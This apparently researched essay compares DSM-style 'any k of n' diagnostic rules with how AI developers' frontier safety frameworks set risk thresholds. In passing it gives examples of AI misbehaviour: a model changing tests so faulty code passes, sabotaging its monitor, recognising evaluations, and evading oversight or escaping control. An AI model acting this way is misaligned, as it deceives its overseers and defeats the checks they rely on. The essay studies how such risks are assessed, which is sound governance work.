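# Should AI Risk Thresholds Use "Any k of n" Checklists Like Those of Psychiatric Diagnosis?

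## What is an "any k of n" rule, and why would anyone apply it to AI?

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's list of psychiatric diagnoses and the criteria for each. Many of those criteria work by counting symptoms. A patient has a major depressive episode, for example, if at least five of nine listed symptoms have been present over the same two weeks, and it mostly does not matter which five. The companies that build the most advanced AI models must similarly decide whether a new model is dangerous, usually from many test results and incident reports, none of which is conclusive on its own. They could also count, and treat a model as dangerous once it shows, say, any three of six agreed warning signs. Hardly anyone has written about whether they should, but psychiatrists have argued over such rules for half a century,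 and much of what they learned is relevant to the choice.

### The depression rule in full

*Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* lists the nine symptoms: depressed mood, much less interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, physical agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or inappropriate guilt, trouble thinking or concentrating, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.

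A diagnosis requires more than a count of symptoms. At least one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure, according to the current criteria as reproduced in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024). The symptoms must be a change from how the person functioned before, and clinicians should not count any that another medical condition clearly explains. The person must also be in significant distress or have trouble functioning, such as at work or socially, and a drug or medication must not be the cause. (*Evaluation of major depression in a routine clinical assessment* lists these last two conditions from the 2000 edition, and they remain in the current one.) Someone who has ever had a manic or hypomanic episode, meaning a spell of abnormally high mood and energy, cannot be diagnosed with major depressive disorder unless a substance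 caused that episode. Cooper (2026), in *The conceptual evolution of exclusion rules in the DSM*, points out that this rule makes it logically impossible to diagnose major depressive disorder and bipolar disorder together.

Whether someone meets the DSM criteria for major depression depends heavily on the conditions attached to the five-of-nine count, which people who talk of "DSM-style checklists" tend to forget. For example, a student before exams might sleep badly, have no appetite, feel tired and restless, and be unable to concentrate. Those are five symptoms, but even if they last two weeks the student does not qualify, because neither low mood nor loss of interest is among them.

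Cooper argues that clinicians cannot agree on diagnoses without exclusions. If a patient with schizophrenia has delusions that have led to symptoms of anorexia, and also has low mood, one clinician might record three diagnoses and another only one. But writing an exclusion requires a view on what causes what, and those views are often contested. An AI checklist would have the same problem. If a model fails a safety test and the engineers then find that the test software was broken, someone needs to have decided beforehand whether the failure counts.

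### Monothetic, polythetic and k of n

A *k-of-n rule* is a rule that a case meets when at least k of n listed indicators are present, whichever they are. An *indicator* is one observable sign: a symptom in a patient, or a test result or an incident for an AI model. Give each indicator the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and a case meets the rule when

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ k

Here k is the *cut-off*, the number of indicators at which the answer changes from no to yes. Every indicator counts equally, and nothing else about the case counts.

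When k equals n, the rule is "all of n", and the category it defines is *monothetic*. Every member must have every listed feature, just as every triangle must be a closed figure with three straight sides. When k is 1, the rule is "any of n", like a fire alarm that sounds when any one detector in the building senses smoke. For every k below n, the category is *polythetic*, which means that each member needs only some of the listed features and no single feature is required. Fellowes notes in *The Value of Categorical Polythetic Diagnoses in Psychiatry* that two people who each have five of nine symptoms may have only one in common. Under an "any of n" rule, two members may have no listed features in common.

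Requiring only one criterion and requiring all n are both special cases of an "any k of n" rule, though they look like alternatives to counting. Someone who thinks one red flag should be enough to hold back an AI model favours k = 1, while a colleague who wants every line of evidence to point the same way before acting favours k = n. Much of their disagreement is about what k should be.

Real criteria often combine several such rules. The depression rule is five of nine *and* one of two. For autism, as Fellowes describes it, a person must show some number of symptoms from each of two lists, one about social communication and the other about repetitive behaviour, so having many symptoms from one list cannot make up for having none from the other.

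### Where the idea came from

In sections 66 and 67 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein made the best-known attack on philosophers' long-held assumption that a proper category needs a feature common to all its members. He used the example of games. Board games, card games and ball games have overlapping similarities, the way some relatives share a nose and others a gait, but no single feature is common to them all. Wittgenstein called this *family resemblance*. According to a commentary cited in *Family resemblance and semantics* (2015), he intended it as an antidote to his own first attempts to define the essence of terms such as "proposition" and "language".

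Morton Beckner, in a 1959 book on biological thought, defined the idea in a way that could be applied to specimens. Van Rijsbergen (1979) quotes the definition in *Automatic Classification*. Given a set of properties, individuals form a group if each has "a large (but unspecified) number" of the properties, and if each property belongs to many of the individuals but none belongs to all. In van Rijsbergen's example, four individuals each have three of the four properties A, B, C and D. If each lacks a different property, no property is common to all four, but any two individuals share two properties.

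Beckner did not specify how many features were required. A k-of-n rule does, so somebody has to defend choosing five, for example, over four or six. Biologists of the time took a different approach, known as numerical taxonomy. They recorded many equally weighted characters for each organism and had a clustering algorithm find the groups, as Sneath summarizes in *This Week's Citation Classic*. DSM-style counts also use equal weighting, but they don't use a clustering algorithm. Psychiatric experts draw up the list and choose the cut-off.

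*Monothetic / polythetic classification* (Hjørland, 2006) reports J. P. Sutcliffe's objection that the theory of polythetic classes is incoherent, because words like "class" and "member" lose their meaning if the members of a group have no property in common. A k-of-n rule seems to escape this objection, since all its members share the property of having at least k of the listed features. But that is little to have in common, which later becomes a practical complaint.

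Psychiatrists adopted explicit criteria because they often disagreed about diagnoses. A 1949 study found only about 20% agreement between clinicians on individual diagnoses (Solomon, 2022, *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories*). According to *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, the first two editions of the DSM (1952 and 1968) gave brief, general descriptions of disorders without specific criteria. Clinicians judged how closely a patient resembled the description. They found this easy to do, but studies in the 1960s indicated that the lack of specified criteria made their diagnoses less reliable. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a comparison of hospital admissions in New York and London in 1970, in which many of the patients whom New York doctors diagnosed with schizophrenia would have been diagnosed with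 manic-depressive illness in London.

The remedy came from a group at Washington University in St. Louis that disagreed with the psychoanalysts who then dominated American psychiatry. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010) traces the work to a discussion group that began in 1967 at the urging of John Feighner, then a trainee doctor. In 1972 the group published explicit criteria for about fifteen disorders, known as the Feighner criteria. Robert Spitzer, a New York psychiatrist who later wrote of the "sorry state of psychiatric diagnosis" in the 1960s (Spitzer, in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*), worked with the St. Louis group on an expanded set for researchers. He then led the third edition of the DSM, DSM-III (1980), and based it on the same kind of explicit criteria.

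Some DSM-III diagnoses required many symptoms. *The Classification of Hysteria and Related Disorders* gives the example of somatization disorder, a condition of many bodily complaints, which required a lifetime history of 14 symptoms out of 37. The St. Louis group's earlier version had required 25 out of 59. The two cut-offs are similar as proportions, 38% and 42%, but a patient with 20 of the 59 symptoms fell short of the old rule and might well have met the new one, depending on which 20 they had.

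Two points from this history carry over to AI. First, according to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the makers of DSM-III concentrated on getting assessors to agree and regarded validation, which means showing that a category picks out something real, as a later step. A checklist may therefore get assessors to agree very well and still leave open whether it is right. Second, Solomon insists that the St. Louis psychiatrists treated their criteria as a revisable proposal for recognising depression, not as a definition of it. The criteria were to be tested against other evidence, such as the later course of the illness or its frequency among relatives. In the same way, a count of warning signs would be evidence that an AI model is dangerous, not a definition of "dangerous".

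### What AI developers have to judge

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds. ("Frontier" refers to the most advanced models of the day.) Its core is a set of *thresholds*, levels of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will respond, for example by strengthening safeguards or delaying a release. Companies word their thresholds differently, but they all need a way to turn a large body of evidence into a yes-or-no answer on whether a threshold has been reached.

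People who call a model dangerous may be talking about what it *can* do. A model has a dangerous capability if it could cause serious harm, either at someone's direction or on its own initiative. One indicator would be that the model, when told to, breaks into a well-defended computer on a sealed test network without human help.

Or they may be talking about what it *tends* to do. *Misalignment* is a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers or users did not intend. If a programmer asks a model to fix a faulty program and the model instead changes the tests so that the faulty program passes, that would be an indicator of misalignment. This habit may appear in a model too weak to hack anything and be absent from a very capable one.

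The distinction affects how evidence should be counted. One clean break-in shows that a model can do it, even after nine failed attempts. But a single altered test is weak evidence of what a model tends to do, so an assessor would want to know how often it happens and in what circumstances. Diagnosing depression is more like judging a tendency, because the criteria concern how a person has been nearly every day for two weeks, not what the person is capable of feeling. The psychiatric precedent therefore probably fits judgments of misalignment better than judgments of capability, though developers' thresholds have mostly been about capability.

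Borrowing from psychiatry to assess AI is not new. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed treating harmful behaviour in AI systems as psychological disorders. For instance, a system that learns to trigger its own reward signal could be described as addicted. Evaluators would detect behaviour that departs from the norm, then classify the disorder behind it using a catalogue of disorders and criteria, an AI counterpart to the DSM. The proposal also called for evidence from inside the system, which the paper compared to brain scans. It did not specify how many of a disorder's criteria would have to hold. A k-of-n rule, like the one used to diagnose depression, would set that number, and it can be applied to AI without assuming that a model can be depressed.

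### How to tell whether a rule works

Suppose assessors apply a three-of-six rule to 100 models, and it later becomes clear which models were dangerous. The numbers below are invented.

| | Truly dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the model | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Rule does not flag it | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that the rule flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe models that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of all assessed models that are dangerous, here 10 out of 100, or 10%.

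The probability that a flagged model is dangerous depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all models that are dangerous, as well as on the rule's accuracy. In the table, 8 of the 17 flagged models are dangerous, or just under half. If the rule were equally accurate but only 1% of models were dangerous, then among 1,000 models it would catch 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and also flag 99 safe ones. Only about one in thirteen flagged models would be dangerous.

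Changing the cut-off, k, moves sensitivity and the false-positive rate in the same direction. Any model with at least three signs also has at least two, so lowering k from three to two can only flag more models, whether dangerous or safe. Adjusting k therefore can't improve one rate without risking the other, though a better list of indicators might.

The table's columns are hard to fill in because someone has to know which models were truly dangerous. Psychiatry has a similar problem, since it has no laboratory test to confirm who truly has a disorder. As Solomon explains, its researchers have had to rely on indirect checks, such as how patients fare in later years, and the results were messy even with many patients to study. AI developers have far fewer cases, and they hope never to see the harm that would confirm a model was dangerous.

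### Why a count appeals, and what it may hide

A checklist has some advantages over the usual alternative, *holistic judgment*, in which experts weigh all the evidence without a fixed formula. A developer can publish the list and the cut-off before it trains the model. Outsiders can then check the tally, and a manager who is eager to release the model will find it harder to dismiss a warning sign after seeing the results. A count also gives an answer when no single test settles the matter. That answer is a yes or a no, which suits the choice between releasing a model and holding it back. Fellowes mentions that doctors and officials similarly use categorical diagnoses to decide who is eligible for treatment or benefits.

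The total may leave out what an assessor most needs to know. Peter Kinderman and three colleagues, in a passage that Fellowes quotes, raise this objection to psychiatric categories. They ask what a label like "schizophrenia" communicates if two people who have it may have no symptoms in common: "Surely a description of a person's real problems would suffice?" Fellowes defends the labels because they direct clinicians to symptoms that are easy to miss, but agrees that clinicians also need an account of the individual patient.

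For AI the loss could be worse, because some signs on a list may be far more serious than others. A list might have six indicators: expert hacking, sabotage of the software that monitors the model, and four kinds of carelessness in how the model reports its own work. A model with three of the careless habits would meet a three-of-six rule, but a model that hacks expertly, sabotages its monitor and reports its work flawlessly would not, because it shows only two of the signs.

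## How do AI developers combine warning signs now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies behind the strongest public AI models, have each published a frontier safety framework. The frameworks define thresholds by joining conditions with "and" and "or", not by counting warning signs the way clinicians count symptoms of depression. Senior staff then judge whether the evidence about a particular model meets a threshold.

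A typical threshold describes an ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack on a well-defended target with no human help. Assessors have to judge that ability from test scores, expert opinions and incident reports. In the depression rule, the count connects what a clinician observes, such as poor sleep in one patient and poor concentration in another, to the diagnosis. AI frameworks mostly use "and" and "or" to combine abilities, and they usually have no formula for getting from test scores to abilities. A k-of-n rule for AI would have to provide one.

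### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds. Two are about help with chemical and biological weapons, and one is about AI systems in a position to commit sabotage. The *automated-research threshold*, for AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, has the most elaborate logic. Anthropic will consider it met if it determines that either of these is true:

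- Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

Anthropic then defines "dramatic acceleration". It must observe *or expect* progress at double the earlier rate, *and* it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues. Leaving that last qualification aside, the rule is:

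threshold met = R or ((O or E) and A)

R stands for full replacement of the researchers, O for an observed doubling, E for an expected doubling, and A for a plausible link to automation.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two years' progress is therefore an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. Anthropic adds that this differs from making researchers twice as productive, since doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. The new rate must also be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

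Each letter in the rule stands for a judgment, such as what counts as "plausible" or what it is reasonable to "expect", even though the rule looks like something a computer could evaluate. The "or" between observing and expecting has already mattered. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A few days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had called it plausible that the company's July models were already past their early-warning threshold, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

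### Anthropic on misalignment

Anthropic's sabotage threshold, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", requires all of its conditions to be met. People must rely heavily on the AI systems, and the systems must have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

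Despite the name, a model can cross this threshold without being misaligned, because the threshold concerns what the systems could do if something directed them towards sabotage. Unlike psychiatric symptoms, two of the conditions, reliance and access, can change while the model stays the same, because they depend on the people around it. A developer could push an unchanged model over the threshold by giving it more passwords.

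Misalignment itself comes in at the next step. For systems over the threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that they will not carry out such sabotage. This argument can be simple at first and rest mostly on the limits of what the systems can do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on "some combination" of four things:

- internal barriers and code review that leave AI models few opportunities for sabotage
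- tests showing that the models are unable to commit irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring or restriction of what the models do inside the company
- evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

This is the most polythetic passage in the policy. Anthropic requires no particular item and, like Beckner, doesn't specify how many are enough. Unlike the symptoms in a diagnosis, the items are signs of safety. A developer with weak evidence about its model's propensities can rely on its monitoring instead. That may be reasonable, but without a k, outsiders can't tell when the developer is relying on monitoring too much.

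Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such an argument. It assesses misalignment through eight numbered claims, some of which rest on further claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious, undiscovered flaw that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of how those models behave. But each of the four is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

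The conclusion is therefore stronger than any single piece of evidence for it. This is justified if the evidence is independent, just as four unreliable witnesses who have never met can be convincing together. It is less justified if one problem could undermine several pieces of evidence at once. For example, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Counting favourable findings would also assume independence, and would make that assumption harder to notice.

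### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was closer to a checklist because it specified evaluations in advance. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced them with what Anthropic calls an affirmative case, in which its staff must argue that a model is still far enough from a threshold. The changelog gives three reasons for the change.

Tests chosen in advance may miss emerging risks. For example, a model that invents a new hacking method could score zero on a list of six tests for familiar methods.

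Such tests may also be too conservative, with models meeting them well before the danger they are meant to indicate. Anthropic's first policy, for example, treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By 2024 Anthropic no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had originally chosen, called for them. It explained that it had chosen the trigger to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. Version 2.0 of the policy made the ability a "checkpoint" instead, which prompts further evaluation and faster preparation.

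The last reason is that Anthropic's most accurate tests changed so often that it made little sense for its board to approve them in advance. For similar reasons, Anthropic dropped several fixed numbers from its testing method, such as a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. It said the science of evaluation was too immature to set the buffer's exact size.

Anthropic moved from explicit tests to arguments, whereas psychiatry had moved from prose descriptions to explicit criteria. The difference makes sense because insomnia was a symptom of depression in 1980 and still is, but a hacking test that separated strong models from weak ones in 2024 can no longer do so once every new model passes it.

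Only some of these reasons are objections to counting warning signs, though. A developer could draw up a new list before each model finishes training, announce the cut-off, and only then run the tests. That would deal with the tests that go out of date, and probably with most of those that are too conservative. It would not help with a danger that nobody thought to put on the list. An affirmative case has a real advantage there, because someone has to explain why the model is safe even if it triggers no warning signs, whereas fixed tests would clear that model to proceed.

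Anthropic's current policy leaves room for disagreement. The company says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Psychiatrists had the same problem in the 1960s. To deal with this, Anthropic has its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final determination. If the public version of a report on a model past the automated-research threshold leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must also examine a fuller version and publish comments.

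### OpenAI: "and" to decide what to watch, "or" to decide what is critical

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets its legal obligations. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework's text dates back to 2023. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time.

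OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to watch most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that existing tools without advanced AI could not cause the same outcome. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability must meet all five criteria, so this is a five-of-five rule and the category it defines is monothetic. Three capabilities currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

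An all-of-n rule can exclude a severe risk that fails only one criterion. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the group that must meet every criterion. It said that building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials and secret knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. If the second reason was decisive, OpenAI removed a potentially enormous danger because it was hard to measure. OpenAI still keeps such risks on a secondary list for research, which softens the effect.

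For the tracked capabilities OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. All three Critical thresholds contain an "or":

- *Biological and chemical.* The model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.
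- *Cybersecurity.* The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.
- *Self-improvement.* The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it brings about a whole generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

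Each is a one-of-two rule. OpenAI calls the two parts of its self-improvement threshold a leading and a lagging indicator, which shows why somemight prefer "or". A superhuman research agent would be an early sign that progress is about to accelerate sharply, but assessors might misjudge whether an agent is superhuman. Several months of fivefold progress would be much harder to misjudge, but by then what OpenAI is worried about would be well under way. If the rule required both, the company would have to wait for the late sign even when the early one was unmistakable.

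Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to detect much the same event, but their cut-offs are far apart. Suppose a developer has no superhuman research agent, but AI assistance makes its progress three times as fast as in 2024, and faster than it would otherwise have expected. The developer has probably passed Anthropic's threshold, which uses a cut-off of two times, but has not reached OpenAI's Critical level, which uses a cut-off of five times.

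One of OpenAI's lesser-known provisions has almost the same structure as the depression rule, which requires a core symptom plus others from the list. OpenAI's secondary list includes "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. If a model has this ability and is also at the High or Critical level in *any* of the three tracked capabilities, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. The provision therefore requires one specific feature plus at least one of three others.

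### Traits without a connecting word

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers of risk. Its top tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the Critical thresholds, with the "OR" in capital letters. The tiers have a different form for loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Tier 2 describes a model whose impact is broadly equal to that of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks. The next sentence adds that the model can reliably evade various detection methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Tier 3 describes a model that surpasses the most expert humans at most complex projects, works on its own for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

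OpenAI presumably means that a model must have all these traits to reach the tier, but it doesn't say so. Suppose a model outperforms every human expert and works alone for weeks, but is very bad at hiding what it is doing. On a strict reading, it doesn't qualify for Tier 3, or for Tier 2, which also requires evasion. It would fall into Tier 1, with models that OpenAI describes as lacking abilities close to those of expert humans. No sensible assessor would put it there, but assessors using their own judgment might disagree about where it belongs.

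OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement, and expects them to change. A k-of-n rule, such as any two of skill, independence and stealth, would at least determine how to classify the clumsy model. But it would classify a stealthy, independent model of modest skill the same way, and the two may not warrant the same response.

### Tests that can clear a model but not convict it

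To judge whether a model meets these definitions, OpenAI runs automated evaluations that measure proxies, which are easier to test than the danger itself. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached the real threshold. In the newer document, OpenAI warns that some of these tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has.

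Suppose a hundred models take a written exam on fixing failed laboratory procedures, and ten of them could help a novice make a biological weapon. All ten pass, since a model that doesn't know the material can't help anyone. Forty others also pass because they know the theory, but they couldn't help anyone carry out the work in a laboratory. The fifty models that fail are not dangerous in this way. A model that passes has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, which is twice the chance before the exam but still far from proof.

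If the fifty models that passed take two more written exams, and the forty bookish ones pass those as well, passing all three exams is no stronger evidence of danger than passing one. This is a serious problem for adding up test results. If each of ten indicators can only rule danger out, a model that meets all ten still hasn't been shown to be dangerous.

The tests also cannot fully rule out danger. OpenAI treats the abilities it draws out of a model in any one test as a lower bound, because users may later find better tools and techniques. When a model fails to show a dangerous ability, the result therefore covers only the methods the testers used.

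When the automated tests are not enough, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can ask for "deep dives" such as attacks by human experts or studies in a real laboratory. If no score has reached its indicative threshold, the committee may conclude that the model is below the High level. If a score has passed its threshold, the committee does not have to conclude that the model has reached High. OpenAI says in both documents that the determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The committee then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

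OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did this with its Astra model in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), before it had enough evidence to say that the model was at the Critical level. If OpenAI always did this, its rule would be fairly strict, since a model would count as dangerous until tests cleared it. But OpenAI describes the practice as something it has done out of an abundance of caution, and does not promise to do it again.

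### Google DeepMind: minimal sets and movable alarms

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. To define one, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then takes the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm. This description is based on version 3.1, from April, the newest version the company listed in July.

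Read literally, that is the purest all-of-n rule in any of the frameworks. If the set is minimal, a model that lacks any one of the abilities can't complete the path. For instance, if an attack on a power grid required a model to find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and stay hidden for a month, a model that could do only the first two would fall short of the level. Some attacks may well fail when one step is missing, which gives this rule a justification that psychiatry never had for its cut-offs. Nobody thinks that five symptoms of depression produce an illness while four are harmless.

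The argument works only if the experts are right about which items are necessary. A model that can't stay hidden for a month might complete an attack in an afternoon, or a human accomplice could supply the skill it lacks. The all-of-n rule would miss such a model because it requires every item. A k-of-n rule with k set slightly below n would catch some of these cases, but it would also flag models that do lack something essential.

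Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that arise below the critical levels, according to Google DeepMind's note on the update. The level for misalignment is called "Stealth and Situational Awareness", and a model must have both abilities to reach it. Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to understand its own circumstances, such as who is watching it and how. DeepMind has counted how many tests of these abilities a model passes, which is closer to a counting rule than the level's wording suggests.

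DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" intended to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. These may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, but DeepMind gives no formula for combining them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

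It is reasonable to let DeepMind adjust an alert threshold that triggers too early, because the alert would also trigger for every later model and people would start to ignore it. But a checklist is attractive partly because managers can't move the threshold after seeing the result, and here the company that wants to release the model can do that. DeepMind can also adjust alert thresholds when AI progresses so fast that its safety buffer looks too thin, so not every adjustment need make release easier.

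DeepMind then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that has reached none of the levels passes automatically. A model that has reached a level for misuse passes only if safeguards have reduced the risk from any external release to an acceptable level *and* security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is adequate. DeepMind can meet the security condition by reaching the security level it recommends, *or* by judging that some other level is adequate, *or* by concluding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

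Adding an alternative with "or" to a definition of danger, such as OpenAI's Critical thresholds, makes it catch more models, but adding one to a condition for approval gives the developer another way to proceed. Rules that count items work the same way. If a seventh item is added to the list, "any three of six warning signs" becomes stricter on developers, while "any three of six safeguards" becomes easier to satisfy.

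For the stealth and awareness level, DeepMind may also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have tendencies that would lead to significant harm, provided that security is adequate. A model that reaches this level because of its abilities can therefore still pass because of its tendencies. This is a reasonable way to combine the two, but it relies heavily on evidence about tendencies, which is harder to collect than evidence about abilities.

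DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That criticism would also apply to much of what OpenAI does.

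### What the law adds

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. According to OpenAI, the California law calls for a document that sets out how the company assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risks, and the European code calls for a public summary of its safety and security framework. OpenAI uses holistic judgment to combine evidence under both, and it mentions no official formula for doing so under either.

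The legal document does change how bad an outcome has to be. Its definition of severe harm includes an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the term for thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Both definitions are "or" rules with numerical cut-offs, but an attack that killed 200 people would be severe under the legal document and not under the framework. The cut-offs are easy to write down in advance, but deciding whether a model could cause that much harm takes judgment.

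### Whether anyone counts

Many more developers have such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, in versions that mostly predate the current ones from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main element they share is the capability threshold, the point at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk and require new protections. Developers well beyond the three largest companies therefore define danger by capability and have to judge from evidence whether a model has reached a threshold.

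The written rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require either any one warning sign or all of them, and the companies rely on judgment where neither fits. None of these rules is a true k-of-n count, which would set the cut-off somewhere between one and all. Anthropic's "some combination" of four kinds of evidence is as flexible as such a rule but doesn't specify how many kinds are needed. DeepMind counts passed tests, but its tracked level still requires both abilities.

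| Developer | What the rule decides | The rule written out | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Is AI automating or dramatically speeding up research? | Models could replace all researchers, OR (progress at double the rate, observed or expected, AND plausibly due to automation) | "Or", with an "and" inside |
| Anthropic | Could AI systems commit catastrophic sabotage? | Heavy reliance AND extensive access AND some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | "And" |
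| Anthropic | Is there a strong argument that they won't? | "Some combination" of four kinds of evidence | Polythetic, with no stated k |
| OpenAI | Should the company track this capability? | All five criteria | "And" (5 of 5) |
| OpenAI | Is a tracked capability Critical? | Either of two abilities or indicators | "Or" (1 of 2) |
| OpenAI | Is a model in the top tier for loss of control? | Superior skill, long independent work and stealth, with no stated rule for partial matches | Probably "and" |
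| OpenAI | Has a model reached a threshold? | Proxy scores first, then all available evidence | Judgment |
| Google DeepMind | Has a model reached a critical level? | Every capability in a minimal set | "And" |
| Google DeepMind | Has it reached the tracked level for misalignment? | Stealth AND situational awareness | "And" (2 of 2) |
| Google DeepMind | Is it time for an alert? | Test results, expert assessments and other sources, with no formula | Judgment |

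## What happened when the warning signs disagreed?

Without a formula for adding up evidence, a developer's staff have to decide what to do when one sign points to danger and another does not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all faced this in 2026. Anthropic changed its answer on automated research from "no" to "yes" over nine months, ultimately relying on a forecast. OpenAI acted on a suspicion about cyberattacks and confirmed it within four weeks. Google DeepMind had some of the same signs as Anthropic but concluded that its research had not sped up significantly.

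### Anthropic and automated research

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

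Anthropic had already prepared for such doubts. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Its policy required a similar document for any model over the threshold, so Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, even though it concluded that the new model had not crossed it. This is a reasonable way to handle a doubtful case when the response takes as little work as writing a report, but it would be much harder if the response were to stop training.

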